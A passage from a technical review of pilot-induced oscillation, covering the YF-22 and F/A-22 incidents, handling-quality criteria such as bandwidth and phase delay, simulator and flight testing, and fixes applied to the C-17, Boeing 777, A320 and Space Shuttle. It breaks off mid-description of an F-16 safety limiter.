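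The two accounts may describe different tests. The simulator pilots had an assigned task that required tight control, whereas recreating the accident would mean starting from the go-around and getting the same response to the raised gear. Failing to recreate the accident would not contradict the other result. The simulator showed that the vectoring-on setting could produce an oscillation of about the right period, but not that a pilot in Morgenfeld's position would inevitably have caused one.

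The same simulator might have exposed the problem before the crash, but Gerald Joyce, the lead engineer for the control laws at General Dynamics, told investigators that the team had done little simulator work on thrust vectoring at sea level. They had mostly tested thrust vectoring at high altitude, where they expected pilots to use it.

### Whether vectoring was supposed to be off

The accounts also differ on whether the crew broke a rule. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* says that flight test procedures required vectoring to be off at low altitude and that the test team did not comply. In Dornheim's account, the flight manual and the aircraft's operating limits did not restrict vectoring. The instruction to turn it off for landing was on the flight test card, the list of steps for a particular flight, and not everyone in the programme knew about the instruction.

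Engineers disagreed about what the instruction was for. The two lead flight test engineers said it was left over from earlier tests, when it protected against a failure of the vectoring system near the ground. The system had since proved reliable, and they would have removed the instruction if anyone had asked. The flight control engineers said vectoring should be off at low altitude for "flight control reasons", but they had not issued an operating limit because they had no known or suspected reason for one.

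The team departed from a written instruction, but "restriction" makes that instruction sound firmer than it was. The four earlier go-arounds with vectoring on show that the departure was not a one-off decision by Morgenfeld. Following the card would still have prevented this jump in sensitivity. The flight test engineers were willing to drop the instruction because they thought it covered only a nozzle failure, but the nozzles were working when the aircraft crashed.

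### The F/A-22 oscillation of 2004

The production aircraft, then called the F/A-22, had a severe pitch oscillation on 28 September 2004. Flight International reported that it was flying at 500 knots and 8,500 feet with two external fuel tanks, in a test of how well it could track another aircraft. It crossed the turbulent wake of its target, an F-16, and began to pitch up and down with growing force. In just over three seconds, the load on the aircraft reached +10.1 g and −11.7 g. The limits for that configuration were +7.33 g and −0.5 g.

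As in the YF-22, the horizontal tail was moving as fast as it could. The investigators considered the pilot's inputs appropriate for the motion he felt, but the inputs ended up 180 degrees out of phase with the g-force and made the oscillation worse. The flight control system then activated an automatic recovery, which overrode the pilot's inputs and held the tail in one position. The aircraft returned to steady flight about 8.5 seconds after the upset and landed safely, with damage estimated at $3.6 million.

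The U.S. Air Force's *Flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005) reports the accident board's finding that the primary cause was a flight control system deficiency that had allowed the aircraft to exceed its limits. The pilot contributed, but the published accounts do not show whether the oscillation would have grown without him, so this accident is less clearly a case of pilot-induced oscillation than the YF-22 crash.

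The 2004 event shows that the later aircraft could still enter a violent oscillation with its tail at the rate limit and its pilot out of phase. Several earlier wake encounters had caused no such oscillation, so the test team had little warning. The event does not show that the YF-22's fault had survived into the production aircraft, because the speed was more than twice as high and the trigger was a wake rather than a change of control laws. The F/A-22 also had 8,500 feet in which to recover, compared with 40 feet for the YF-22.

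## Testing an aircraft before the oscillation happens

According to Moorhouse, designers in the YF-22's day typically did not check whether an aircraft was susceptible to oscillation. The National Research Council's committee recommended that they assume it is susceptible until tests show otherwise. The checks start with cheap calculations and end with flights that carry some risk:

1. Measure how the aircraft's pitch attitude responds to the stick over a range of frequencies.
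2. Calculate two numbers from that response, bandwidth and phase delay, and compare them with published limits.
3. Find the commands that drive the control surfaces to their top speed, and the mode changes that alter the response.
4. Ask pilots to fly tasks that force them to control tightly, first in a simulator and then in the air.

The same steps apply to roll, with bank angle in place of pitch attitude. Engineers need to repeat them whenever they change the flight control system.

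### Bandwidth and phase delay

To measure the response, a test pilot moves the stick back and forth in a smooth wave, slowly at first and then faster. At each frequency, engineers record how far the nose moves for a given stick movement and how far it lags behind the stick. The loop is open, so the result describes the aircraft alone.

Bandwidth, ωBW, is the frequency at which the attitude lags the stick by 135 degrees. At this frequency, a pilot who added no lag would have a phase margin of 45 degrees. The full definition also requires that the pilot could double the gain without making the loop unstable, and bandwidth is the lower of the frequency limits set by the two requirements. A higher bandwidth lets a pilot control faster motions without having to anticipate them.

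To find the phase delay, τp, engineers measure the lag again at twice the neutral-stability frequency, ω180 (where the lag is 180 degrees), and calculate

τp = (lag at 2ω180 − 180) / (57.3 × 2ω180)

The 57.3 converts degrees to radians, so the result is in seconds. With a long phase delay, the loop goes from stable to unstable over a narrow range of pilot gain.

For landing, the National Research Council's committee gives limits of 1 to 6 radians per second for bandwidth and a maximum phase delay of 0.15 seconds. For rapid manoeuvring and precise tracking, the maximum phase delay is 0.19 seconds. For roll, it is about 0.17 seconds, provided that engineers have separately chosen the best stick sensitivity.

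For example, an idealised aircraft's stick might command a pitch rate after an effective delay of 0.35 seconds. As in the crossover model, 90 degrees of the lag comes from accumulation and the rest comes from the delay.

- The lag is 135 degrees when the delay contributes 45 degrees, so the bandwidth is π/(4 × 0.35), or 2.24 radians per second.
- The lag is 180 degrees when the delay contributes 90 degrees, so ω180 is π/(2 × 0.35), or 4.49 radians per second.
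- At twice that frequency, 8.98 radians per second, the delay contributes 180 degrees and the total lag is 270 degrees.
- The phase delay is therefore 90/(57.3 × 8.98), or 0.175 seconds.

The bandwidth is acceptable, but the phase delay is over 0.15 seconds, so the criterion classifies this aircraft as prone to oscillate during landing. It would pass the limit for precise tracking, which is looser. That seems backwards, since precise tracking is more demanding than landing. Engineers fitted these limits to pilot ratings instead of deriving them from theory, so the difference may reflect which aircraft they had data for.

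### How far to trust the boundaries

The boundaries separate good aircraft from bad very well in a series of flight experiments called Have PIO, but engineers had used those flights to set the boundaries. Boeing's airliners are a fairer test, because the original data came mainly from fighters and research aircraft. The 747, 757, 767 and 777 all had pitch phase delays below 0.14 seconds. This shows that the criterion does not wrongly flag these aircraft, but not that it would identify an airliner prone to oscillation.

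Whether a borderline aircraft passes depends on how engineers measure the delay. The committee's chart places the Enterprise just on the failing side of the boundary. For an idealised aircraft, phase delay is half the effective delay. The estimate of 0.264 seconds by Teper and colleagues would therefore give a phase delay of 0.13 seconds, which passes, while the Air Force's figure of 0.38 seconds would give 0.19 seconds, which fails.

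The result can also depend on whether engineers measure how far the pilot moves the control or how hard the pilot pushes it. In roll, the 777's phase delay was always below 0.14 seconds when Boeing measured the control wheel's position, but between 0.2 and 0.34 seconds when it measured the force. With a limit of 0.17 seconds, the aircraft passes only if position is used. Pilots found no tendency to oscillate, even in simulated refuelling, so the position result was correct in this case.

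Other criteria include average phase rate, which is phase delay in different units and with a different boundary, and the Neal-Smith method. The Neal-Smith method models a pilot achieving a set level of performance, and calculates how much anticipation this requires and how strongly the loop then resonates. The committee applied each criterion to the same idealised aircraft, and the table gives the shortest delay at which each predicts an oscillation.

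| Criterion | Aircraft's effective delay (s) |
|---|---|
| Neal-Smith, with limits from the Moscow Aviation Institute | 0.29 |
| Phase delay, landing | 0.30 |
| Ralph Smith's criterion | 0.34 |
| Phase delay, precise tracking | 0.38 |
| Average phase rate | 0.40 |

The committee found this agreement encouraging, but the idealised aircraft is an easy case because all its extra lag comes from a single delay. On real aircraft the criteria give less consistent results, and Ralph Smith's criterion produced many false alarms. The committee advised designers to calculate all the criteria and investigate further if any result was marginal.

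### What linear criteria miss

All these criteria assume that the aircraft responds in proportion to the stick, so they miss oscillations that depend on rate limiting, like those of the X-15 and YF-12. Engineers must also check how large a command each control surface can follow. If the idealised aircraft's elevator can move at up to 40 degrees per second and the command oscillates at 4.49 radians per second, rate limiting begins at an amplitude of 8.9 degrees and is fully developed at 16.6 degrees. If the stick can command larger movements than the elevator can follow, the linear result covers only the smaller corrections.

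One remedy, which Klyde applied to the X-15, is to recalculate the bandwidth for larger and larger commands. Another is to find the frequency at which the control surface reaches its top speed and see whether the aircraft's gain and lag at that frequency fall in a "forbidden" region, where other aircraft have oscillated. When the committee wrote in 1997, nobody had validated that region with pilots in a simulator.

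Linear criteria can also miss an oversensitive stick. Doubling the aircraft's gain halves the pilot gain needed to make the loop unstable, but it doesn't change the aircraft's bandwidth or phase delay. The criteria assume that designers have already chosen a suitable gain. The committee considered the lack of data on suitable gains a major gap, especially for new kinds of stick.

Mode changes need separate tests. Engineers measure the response in each mode and then test the switch between modes, including with the stick held off-centre, as it was when the YF-22's gear came up. The committee's list includes disconnecting the autopilot in severe turbulence, changes at touchdown, and failures. The number of combinations soon becomes very large. For an experimental F-8 with digital fly-by-wire, Boeing spent a year looking for "sneak circuits", combinations of conditions that cause an unplanned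 event without any hardware failing. According to a NASA history of the programme (2023), the analysis found 76 probable cases and led Boeing to recommend 12 design changes.

Saab, which builds the JAS 39, developed a test that does not depend on guessing the trigger. The National Research Council calls it the "klonk" method, after the stick hitting its stops:

1. Pull the stick fully back and hold it for a chosen time.
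2. Push it fully forward and hold it until the nose reaches its highest point.
3. Pull it fully back and hold it until the nose reaches its lowest point.
4. Repeat the last two steps, perhaps until the stick has hit the stops ten times, while adding full roll commands that fade during each hold.

During the test, the stick always opposes the nose's movement, much as it does when the pilots Gibson described bang a short stick from side to side. The aircraft passes if it stays stable and controllable. Engineers then repeat the test with different hold times and roll commands. The method exposed the kind of growing delay that caused the second JAS 39 crash.

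### The F-8 flights with added delay

Pilots flew the same F-8 to find out how much delay matters in different tasks. *In-Flight Evaluation of Pure Time Delays in Pitch and Roll* (Berry, 1985) describes 16 flights in which four test pilots made 170 evaluations. About 0.13 seconds already passed between a stick movement and the control surface's response. The pilot could add 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 or 0.20 seconds, separately in pitch and roll. The extra delay affected only the pilot's commands, so the automatic stabiliser worked as usual, unlike in Smith's calculations for the Enterprise.

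The landings imitated the Shuttle's, with the engine at idle, a steep glide and a touchdown speed of about 190 knots. Pilots rated each configuration on the Cooper-Harper scale. Berry fitted a straight line to the ratings for each task and used its slope to measure sensitivity to delay. The table shows the results in calm air.

| Task | What the pilot had to do | Sensitivity in pitch | Sensitivity in roll |
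|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | Land anywhere on a 15,000-foot runway | Lowest | Lowest |
| Spot landing | Touch down at the 5,000-foot marker | Intermediate | Close to a normal landing |
| Offset spot landing | Line up with the runway's edge, move to the centreline from 100 feet up, then land at the marker | Highest, about twice that of a normal landing | Intermediate |
| Formation flying | Move quickly into a refuelling position and hold it | Intermediate | Highest |

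The aircraft and the delay were the same in every row, so the differences come from the task. The delay did the most harm when the pilot had to make a large correction and then stop precisely. This supports the explanation for why the Enterprise handled well on the lakebed and badly on the runway.

Turbulence had an even larger effect in roll, but only a slight one in pitch. In one landing with just 0.06 seconds of added delay, a sideways gust near the ground set off a roll oscillation, and the pilot rated the aircraft 6. In formation flight with 0.14 seconds added, the pilot had to abandon the task to stop the oscillation, and rated the aircraft 7. Berry had no measurements of the turbulence, so the size of its effect may differ in other conditions.

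The pilots knew which delay they had selected, and usually flew the delays in increasing order. Berry argued that their ratings were still objective because they were experienced, did not know each other's ratings, and agreed well. But the four pilots might also have agreed because they all expected delay to make the aircraft worse. That expectation could have exaggerated the overall effect of delay, though it is less likely to explain why one task was twice as sensitive to delay as another.

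The flights also showed that testing in the air is risky. The digital F-8 flew 169 times in this phase of its programme without damage, but NASA records that one flight included a runaway pilot-induced oscillation. A pilot could remove the added delay by pushing a button, but still had to recover the aircraft close to the ground.

### Why simulators missed the Shuttle's fault

Simulators avoid that danger, but NASA had trouble reproducing the Enterprise's pitch oscillation in them. Powers compares four simulators that NASA used after the 1977 landing.

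| Simulator | Motion | Landing | Close tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-base simulator | None | No landing evaluation | Reproduced the oscillation, but only after engineers tuned the task |
| Flight Simulator for Advanced Aircraft | Moving cab | Little tendency to oscillate | PIO ratings around 3 |
| Vertical Motion Simulator | Cab that moves up to 30 feet up or down | PIO ratings differed considerably from those in flight | No comparison reported |
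| Total In-Flight Simulator | A real aircraft that imitated the Shuttle | Unwanted motions were common | PIO ratings around 3 |

Even in flight, pilots who were used to the simulated Shuttle could make a straight-in landing with little sign of trouble. NASA therefore made the task harder than a normal landing for a later comparison between the Vertical Motion Simulator and flight. The pilot had to move 150 feet sideways from a height of 100 feet, and then met a vertical gust of 15 feet per second at about 50 feet.

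The average Cooper-Harper ratings from the ground and the air were within half a point of each other, but the pilots had different reasons for their ratings. On the ground, they were concerned almost entirely with controlling the flight path, while in the air they were also worried about oscillating.

Powers concluded that flight was the only reliable way to evaluate the landing of an aircraft with this fault, and that even flight tests needed an artificially hard task. His explanation that simulators lack the urgency of flight is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate urgency as the cause, because the moving-base simulators also showed the runway through a television camera pointed at a model and could reproduce only part of the aircraft's motion.

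The tracking task worked much better. In close formation, PIO ratings from the ground and in-flight simulators were nearly the same. On the fixed-base simulator, engineers set the target 100 feet away and allowed ten seconds to reach it, because those values reproduced the frequencies in the Enterprise's flight record. They could then test changes to the control system cheaply. But they needed the flight record to set up the task, so the task's success does not show that the simulator could have predicted the oscillation.

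The National Research Council's committee was more optimistic about ground simulators, though its members disagreed fiercely. It concluded that even a fixed-base simulator can reveal many problems if the task is hard enough and engineers look for subtler signs than an oscillation. The 777's fault, for example, appeared in the simulator as extra work for the pilot and poorer accuracy. Engineers could reproduce only some of the severe oscillations from flight tests in simulators. But every aircraft that had oscillated severely in flight showed some tendency to do so in the simulator, with every pilot.

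The committee bases part of its case on its members' memories of faults that simulators had exposed and designers had fixed. Such successes are hard to check because a corrected fault never appears in flight. A US Army helicopter programme provides better evidence. Simulator tests using precisely defined, aggressive manoeuvres predicted a problem that many pilots had not encountered in the test aircraft. The problem appeared in flight only when pilots flew the same manoeuvres.

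Engineers have also ignored correct warnings. Gibson described an aircraft that oscillated on each of its first five flights and went into a growing oscillation while landing on the sixth. A simulator had already revealed the fault, but the team had dismissed the result because "pilots wouldn't fly like that". Simulators can also give false warnings because drawing the view adds delay, so engineers can easily blame the simulator for a fault in the aircraft.

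### Tasks that force tight control

Test pilots can deliberately raise their gain by trying to remove every error, however small, as aggressively as they can. Engineers call this "handling qualities during tracking". The National Research Council suggests tasks such as holding formation to within 2 feet, flying along a runway at a height of about 5 feet, and putting a refuelling probe into the basket without touching its webbing. It also suggests following a target whose motion combines several sine waves, the kind of motion McRuer and Krendel preferred for measuring pilots.

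The committee preferred realistic tasks, partly because managers are more likely to believe the results. It also wanted some unrealistic ones, since a rare emergency may demand more of the pilot than any normal flight. It rejected "a pilot would never do that" as a reason to leave a sequence of commands untested.

Members of the committee experienced the effect in a Learjet that could imitate other aircraft. They approached an airport lined up with a ditch 300 feet to one side of the runway, and at about 150 feet the instructor told the pilot to move across and land. This was easy with the normal controls. When the instructor simulated slower actuators, the aircraft still flew normally until the pilot began the sidestep, then oscillated close to the ground. The instructor broke off the landing. On the next approach, the pilot avoided the oscillation by flying differently with the same slow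 actuators.

That last approach would have counted as a pass, so it matters who flies the test and what they already know. Test pilots adapt to a faulty aircraft quickly and often without noticing, which makes their comments on a first flight especially valuable. Boeing found that its customers' pilots first encountered several of the 777's oscillations, which its own pilots could then usually reproduce. Airbus tries to include pilots who are new to the aircraft, test pilots who rarely provoke oscillations, and pilots with experience of them.

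### The narrowing flight corridor

The F-14 team had moved towards its tanker in stages without making the pilot's task more exacting. A boundary-avoidance task instead keeps the aircraft and the type of path the same but shrinks the permitted error until the pilot fails. In *Neural mechanisms underlying catastrophic failure in human-machine interaction during aerial navigation*, Saproo, Shih and colleagues (2016) used such a task while recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and pupil size.

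The subjects were 12 healthy volunteers aged 19 to 33, who are not described as pilots. Each had at least an hour of practice. The analysis covers nine, because equipment problems or poor EEG recordings ruled out the other three. The subjects steered a simulated aircraft up and down through a series of boxes, about one every two seconds. The boxes became smaller after 30 seconds and again after 60, and missing one ended the run. The aircraft responded after a lag of 0.2 or 0.3 seconds and then tended to oscillate.

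As the boxes shrank, the subjects pushed the stick harder and moved it faster, and the aircraft's heading fell further out of phase with their inputs. The subjects also failed sooner. The aircraft's dynamics did not change during a run, so this is good evidence that a tighter tolerance alone can move a person towards the conditions for an oscillation.

Using EEG, Saproo and colleagues could distinguish large boxes from smaller ones better than chance for every subject. Fast activity, at 32 to 55 hertz, gave the most accurate results. Slower activity over the front and centre of the head, at 4 to 7 hertz, was less accurate, but its accuracy fell less when they removed muscle signals or tested the method on a new person. The subjects' pupils also widened as the boxes shrank.

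Saproo and colleagues tested whether the EEG could predict an oscillation. They ranked the runs by the strength of stick movements between 0.3 and 1.8 hertz in the last five seconds. The EEG signal differed between the top and bottom quarters over roughly the last ten seconds. But strong stick movements in this range are not necessarily an oscillation, because the measure does not show whether the aircraft was about 180 degrees out of phase. A person working hard to follow a winding path could also score highly. The result suggests that EEG can track how hard someone is working, but it does not establish that EEG can warn of an oscillation in a real cockpit.

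### What a passed test establishes

Passing the linear criteria is good evidence that an aircraft won't have a Category I oscillation, the kind caused by excessive lag in an otherwise proportional response. The National Research Council's committee judged that aircraft meeting the phase-delay, average-phase-rate and Ralph Smith criteria have a minimal risk of one. Passing gives almost no information about the risk from rate limiting or mode changes.

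A flight test checks the whole aircraft, but only for the tasks, pilots and conditions in the test. It can also miss a rare oscillation. If an aircraft oscillates on one in 100 demanding approaches, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 approaches will all go smoothly. A team would need about 300 approaches for a 95 percent chance of seeing the oscillation even once, and the F-8 delay study had only 170 evaluations. This calculation assumes that every approach is equally likely to trigger the oscillation. Pilots learn to avoid it, so the team could need more approaches.

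Tests that provoke the fault are therefore more useful than many ordinary flights. Even so, the National Research Council's committee thought some risk remains throughout the life of a fleet. In *Design and Validation of Flight Control Law Changes*, Shweyk and Weltz describe changes that Boeing designed for the C-17A military transport after roll oscillations during approach and landing.

An aircraft may meet a published standard without anyone having required the test. The US Department of Defense (1997) cancelled its flying-qualities standard, MIL-STD-1797A, and kept the technical content in a handbook "for guidance only". Work on a later version was under way by 2020, when Mitchell, Klyde and colleagues (2020) reported on NASA's research for it in *NASA's Flying Qualities Research Contributions to MIL-STD-1797C*.

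A pass also applies only to the version of the aircraft the team tested, and a software update can change the control laws of a fly-by-wire aircraft. The National Research Council's committee urged manufacturers and regulators to test such updates properly and to train pilots before they fly with them.

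## Preventing the oscillation and stopping one under way

In the crossover model, the loop reaches its stability limit at ωc = π/(2τ), so engineers can help keep it stable by shortening the delay τ or lowering the gain. They can also smooth out sudden changes in the aircraft's behaviour, let the control surfaces move faster, or make the pilot's task easier. Each remedy has drawbacks, and one round of changes may not be enough.

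### Removing delay

The C-17 transport needed two rounds of fixes. On 22 June 1993, a test crew was approaching to land with one hydraulic system out of action. The pilot used the rudder to correct for a crosswind, the wings began to rock, and the pilot's attempts to level them led to a roll oscillation of about 0.5 hertz. According to *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, the aircraft was banked nearly 10 degrees at about 15 feet above the ground. High gains in both the pilot's command path and the automatic feedback produced commands for the ailerons to move faster than they could.

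The engineers lowered the total gain in roll and removed lag from the control system. Some of the lag came from filters that stop the controls from exciting vibrations in the airframe. The engineers retuned the filters they needed and deleted the others.

Nobody reported another oscillation for several years. *Design and Validation of Flight Control Law Changes*, by Shweyk and Weltz, describes how the problem returned after October 2001, when crews were flying heavily loaded C-17s in combat conditions, sometimes at night. The first fix had been adequate only for less demanding flying, and some aircraft scraped a wing or landed hard.

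In the second redesign, Boeing deleted another filter from the pilot's roll command. The filter had a time constant of 0.02 seconds, so it added only about 2 degrees of lag at the oscillation's frequency of about 2 radians per second, and removing it could not have stopped the oscillation by itself. Boeing also added lead to the spoilers, the panels on top of the wing that help the aircraft roll. With lead, the spoilers respond to how fast the command is changing as well as to its size, so they start moving earlier.

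Designers cannot simply remove every filter. Powers notes in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* that the Space Shuttle needed its structural and smoothing filters because its automatic feedback had a high gain. Adding lead also has a drawback, because the control surface must then move faster to follow a rapid stick movement.

### Lowering the gain

On 24 July 1994, a Boeing 777 on a test flight touched down and its speedbrakes deployed automatically, which pitched the nose down. The pilot pulled back, the nose rose too far, and the pilot pushed forward. The cycle repeated twice at 0.4 hertz, with the elevators moving at their top speed. A similar event followed later that day. The first five test pilots to land the aircraft had done so without difficulty.

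Boeing first changed the timing of the speedbrakes to weaken the trigger for the oscillation, and removed a delay that appeared when the pilot reversed a large input. A test pilot then tried to hold an exact pitch attitude on the runway with the nosewheel still in the air. A small oscillation remained, but it disappeared in a backup mode that lacked the normal control law's integrator. An integrator adds up an error over time and keeps moving the elevator until the error is gone, so its output lags behind the error.

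Boeing cut the integrator's gain from 8 to 3 only at touchdown, which left the normal control law unchanged in flight. In the next test, the pilot captured attitudes of 7.5, 6 and 5 degrees in turn, with good control throughout. The first two changes had not stopped the oscillation, so this result is good evidence that the integrator was the main fault.

Before an Airbus A320 oscillated in roll at Washington in 1995, there had been about ten similar incidents, all in gusty winds and with the same partial flap setting. Airbus advised crews to use full flaps in turbulence where possible, and developed new software that made the aircraft less sensitive in roll to the sidestick.

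The Washington crew's airline, Northwest Airlines, had not installed the software, and its pilots did not know about the advice on flaps. The French and American authorities had not made the software mandatory, and Airbus's bulletin did not make clear how much the software improved the handling. The software later became mandatory. By 1997 operators had reported no further problems, although that was only two years later and pilots often fail to report such events.

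Lower gain can leave the pilot with too little control. In its second redesign, Boeing cut the C-17's roll gain, mainly for large stick movements. Shweyk and Weltz found that the aircraft then responded better in small manoeuvres and about the same in medium ones, but took slightly longer to roll through a large angle. They argue that the slower roll matters little, because pilots had trouble stopping large rolls accurately before the change.

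Three test pilots compared the old control laws with an early version of the new ones in a ground simulator. Shweyk and Weltz list 38 of the more than 100 runs, 19 with each set of laws. The pilots noted an oscillation in 11 of the listed runs with the old laws and 4 with the new. Because these runs were selected and the flight test was still to come, the improvement in service could be smaller.

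### Avoiding abrupt changes of control law

The C-17's lower gain created a new problem: after a serious failure, the pilot might need all the roll control available. Boeing therefore added software that restores the full gain if the aircraft is rolling much more slowly than it should. This is a change of control law in flight, like the one that triggered the YF-22's oscillation, so Boeing restricted it in several ways:

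- The gain rises only if the pilot is holding a large stick deflection.
- It does not rise while the pilot is rapidly reversing the stick, so an oscillating pilot does not get more gain.
- It can never exceed the gain of the old control law.
- It falls back at fixed rates, and only very slowly while the pilot is still using moderate stick.

These restrictions can keep the change out of normal flight but not out of emergencies, when a pilot is likely to be controlling most tightly. Engineers have to test the extra mode in those conditions.

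### Raising or managing rate limits

Control surfaces that can move faster fall behind their commands less often. Some limits come from the hydraulics, and raising those may require new hardware. Others exist only in software, as on the C-17, where the computers limited spoiler and aileron commands to 60 degrees per second. Boeing removed that limit. Its simulation predicted a significant benefit for extending the spoilers, but none for retracting them or for the ailerons.

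Designers sometimes put a software limit on one function so that it cannot use up the speed that the automatic stabiliser needs. Removing such a limit from an unstable aircraft could make it more dangerous.

Engineers can also change how pitch and roll control share the available elevon speed. On the Enterprise, pitch commands had priority, which delayed the roll response. NASA revised this logic before the first orbital flight to weaken the interaction between pitch and roll. The revision did not make the elevons faster, so large simultaneous pitch and roll demands could still exceed their maximum speed.

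### Making the task easier

NASA reduced the need for quick, tight corrections by having Shuttle pilots aim for a touchdown speed instead of a fixed point. Powers compared this new task with earlier F-8 flights that had measured how delay affected different landings, and judged its difficulty to be between that of the easy F-8 landing and the demanding one.

This remedy does not correct the fault in the aircraft, and it depends on the task staying easy. If the task gets harder, the oscillation can return, as it did in the C-17. Powers gives the example of a Shuttle pilot taking over from a failed automatic landing near the ground, who would have to control the flight path closely whatever the usual procedure.

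### Filters that detect an oscillating pilot

An adaptive filter lowers the gain only when the pilot's inputs look like an oscillation. The Shuttle's filter estimates the frequency of the stick movements and, as the frequency rises, reduces the stick shaping that gives large movements extra effect. At its strongest, it makes the command almost proportional to the stick movement. Because it changes only the gain, it avoids the delay that an ordinary filter would add by smoothing rapid inputs.

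Powers wanted to keep pilots' control below about 3 radians per second, since the Shuttle's tendency to oscillate rose sharply as they controlled it more tightly. In a research aircraft that imitated the Shuttle, the filter reduced this tendency during demanding landings. He thought it gave some protection against large oscillations near the ground but did not significantly improve the handling. NASA also doubled the force needed to move the stick, partly so that pilots would notice their own large inputs, since they could hardly see or feel the pitching itself.

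Bailey and Smith tested similar filters in the NT-33 research aircraft (*An In-Flight Investigation of Pilot-Induced Oscillation Suppression Filters*, 1981). Their main type of filter estimated frequency by dividing the stick's average speed by its average displacement. In a smooth swing of amplitude A and frequency ω, the average speed is proportional to A × ω and the average displacement to A, so the ratio depends only on the frequency.

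Three test pilots made 40 evaluations, each with at least two landings. They did not know which aircraft the NT-33 was imitating or whether it had a filter. The table gives their Cooper-Harper ratings (lower is better).

| Simulated aircraft | No filter | Weak filter | Medium filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good handling | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Same, with 0.14 seconds of added delay | 9, 9 | 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 4, 5 |
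| Same, with a lag that makes it sluggish | 7, 7, 8 | 10 | 6, 8, 8 | 8 |

The strong filter greatly improved the aircraft with added delay but not the sluggish one. Bailey and Smith think the loss of control power outweighed any benefit because that aircraft was already slow to respond. With the weak filter, the pilot rated the sluggish aircraft uncontrollable.

The medium filter was erratic. One pilot unknowingly flew it twice on the delayed aircraft and rated it 5 the first time and 9 the second. The filter kept changing the gain during the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown. The pilot holds the stick back during the flare. By Bailey and Smith's formula, a full cut in gain with the stick 3 inches back almost halves the command even though the pilot has not moved the stick, and the pilot then has to correct the change.

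The strong filter, the most successful of the adaptive filters, avoided this because it was at its minimum gain for almost the whole flare and so hardly adapted. Even so, a permanently lower gain may not work as well. When Bailey and Smith halved the gain of the delayed aircraft without a filter, the pilot still rated it 9.

The filter and the halved gain may have produced different results because only the filter changed how the command grows with stick movement. At full strength, the filter left 75 percent of the command for a 1-inch stick movement but only 41 percent for a 5-inch movement, so the command per inch stayed nearly constant. Halving the gain reduced every command by the same proportion, so larger movements still had a disproportionate effect, and a pilot can cancel a uniform reduction by moving the stick further. This explanation rests on one evaluation of the halved gain and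 two of the full-strength filter.

Bailey and Smith also tried filters that responded to how fast the stick moved. With these filters, the delayed aircraft received ratings of 8, 8, 10 and 10. One of the 10s does not measure the filter's effect, because the filter never activated in that case.

### Letting go of the controls

The simplest way to stop an oscillation in a stable aircraft is to release the stick, which cuts the pilot's gain to zero. Holding the stick still also breaks the loop, because the input no longer changes in response to the error. But if the pilot holds the stick away from the centre, the constant input may keep the aircraft rolling or pitching.

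A Tornado, a European strike aircraft, seems to have recovered this way by accident. The pilot was flying close to the ground on autopilot, misinterpreted two of its actions and disconnected it. An oscillation developed in pitch and roll, and the control surfaces were soon moving as fast as they could. Pitch commands had priority, as on the Enterprise, so the pilot's roll corrections did not reach the surfaces. The pilot then began searching a panel for a switch and stopped making corrections.

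Near the ground there may be no time for this. An aircraft 15 feet up and descending at 10 feet per second will land in 1.5 seconds, but one cycle of the C-17's oscillation took about 2 seconds. Even if the swing stopped at once, the aircraft might hit the ground with a wing low. During refuelling, the tanker is only a few feet away and the probe may be caught in the basket. The F-14 pilot who cut power as soon as the oscillation began still ended up above the tanker's tail.

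Climbing away gives the pilot more room but does not by itself end the oscillation. The A320 crew at Washington broke off the landing below 50 feet, about 12 seconds after the rolling began, and the rolling continued for roughly another 18 seconds.

Letting go also fails if the aircraft itself is unstable. The Wright brothers could not have steadied the 1903 Flyer by releasing its controls. Computers stabilise most modern unstable aircraft, so letting go can work if the control surfaces move fast enough to carry out the computers' corrections, which they did not in the second JAS 39 crash.

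### Help from a second pilot

In the 1993 C-17 incident, the co-pilot made inputs opposite to the pilot's for two cycles. The aircraft steadied and the crew climbed away. In the first 777 event, the other pilot also intervened, and the oscillation ended as the nosewheel touched the runway.

A second pilot can help by opposing the first pilot's inputs, because this reduces the total command that reaches the aircraft. But a second pilot who tries to correct the aircraft's motion sees the same delayed response as the first, and could add to the gain. It is safer for one pilot to take control and make small inputs, or none. Neither incident shows how much the second pilot contributed, because the 777's nosewheel also helped to stop its oscillation and the C-17's pilot may have eased off.

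### Automatic detection and warning

Pilots often do not recognise an oscillation, so engineers have tried to detect it automatically. For the C-17, Boeing used a program called ROVER (Real-time Oscillation Verifier), which looks for four signs at once:

- the roll rate varies by at least 12 degrees per second from one extreme to the other;
- the stick moves through at least 4.5 inches, half its full range;
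- the frequency is between 1 and 8 radians per second;
- the roll rate is at least 75 degrees out of phase with the stick.

In a steady oscillation, bank angle lags roll rate by another 90 degrees, so under the last condition the bank angle lags the stick by at least 165 degrees, close to the 180 degrees in Klyde's definition.

Shweyk and Weltz report good general agreement between ROVER and the pilots, but they compare totals. With the old control laws, for instance, the pilots noted no oscillation in 8 runs and ROVER found none in 10. The agreement is weaker when the runs are compared one by one. ROVER detected 9 of the 15 oscillations that pilots noted, and it raised 3 alarms when the pilot had noted nothing. Pilot error may explain some of the disagreement, and Boeing had set the thresholds using large oscillations from actual flights. A crew relying on those settings would still miss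 many smaller oscillations.

Detecting the oscillation also takes time. At 2 radians per second, half a cycle lasts 1.6 seconds, and the T-38's oscillation reached ±5 g in less time than that. Klyde developed a system that instead compares the control surface's position with where it would be if it had followed the pilot's command without rate limiting. When the gap becomes too large, the stick pushes back against the pilot and the system reduces the gain. The push restores some of the warning that pilots of older aircraft got when a hydraulic valve reached its stop.

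Test pilots flew the system in a Learjet, and combining force with lower gain significantly reduced losses of control. The system measures the effect of rate limiting, so it would not detect an oscillation caused by delay alone. Klyde's later version compares the whole aircraft's response with an ideal one, so it can respond to other faults. The pilots preferred settings that kept the response proportional or nearly proportional to their inputs. This fits Bailey and Smith's experience with the medium filter, whose changing gain made the aircraft hard to predict.

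### When a limiter and a pilot share control

Some systems go further and override part of the pilot's command. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests of such a limiter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The limiter keeps the aircraft within set boundaries, such as a minimum altitude, by blending the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

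The weight λ depends on h, the safety margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre began immediately:

λ = e^(−βh)

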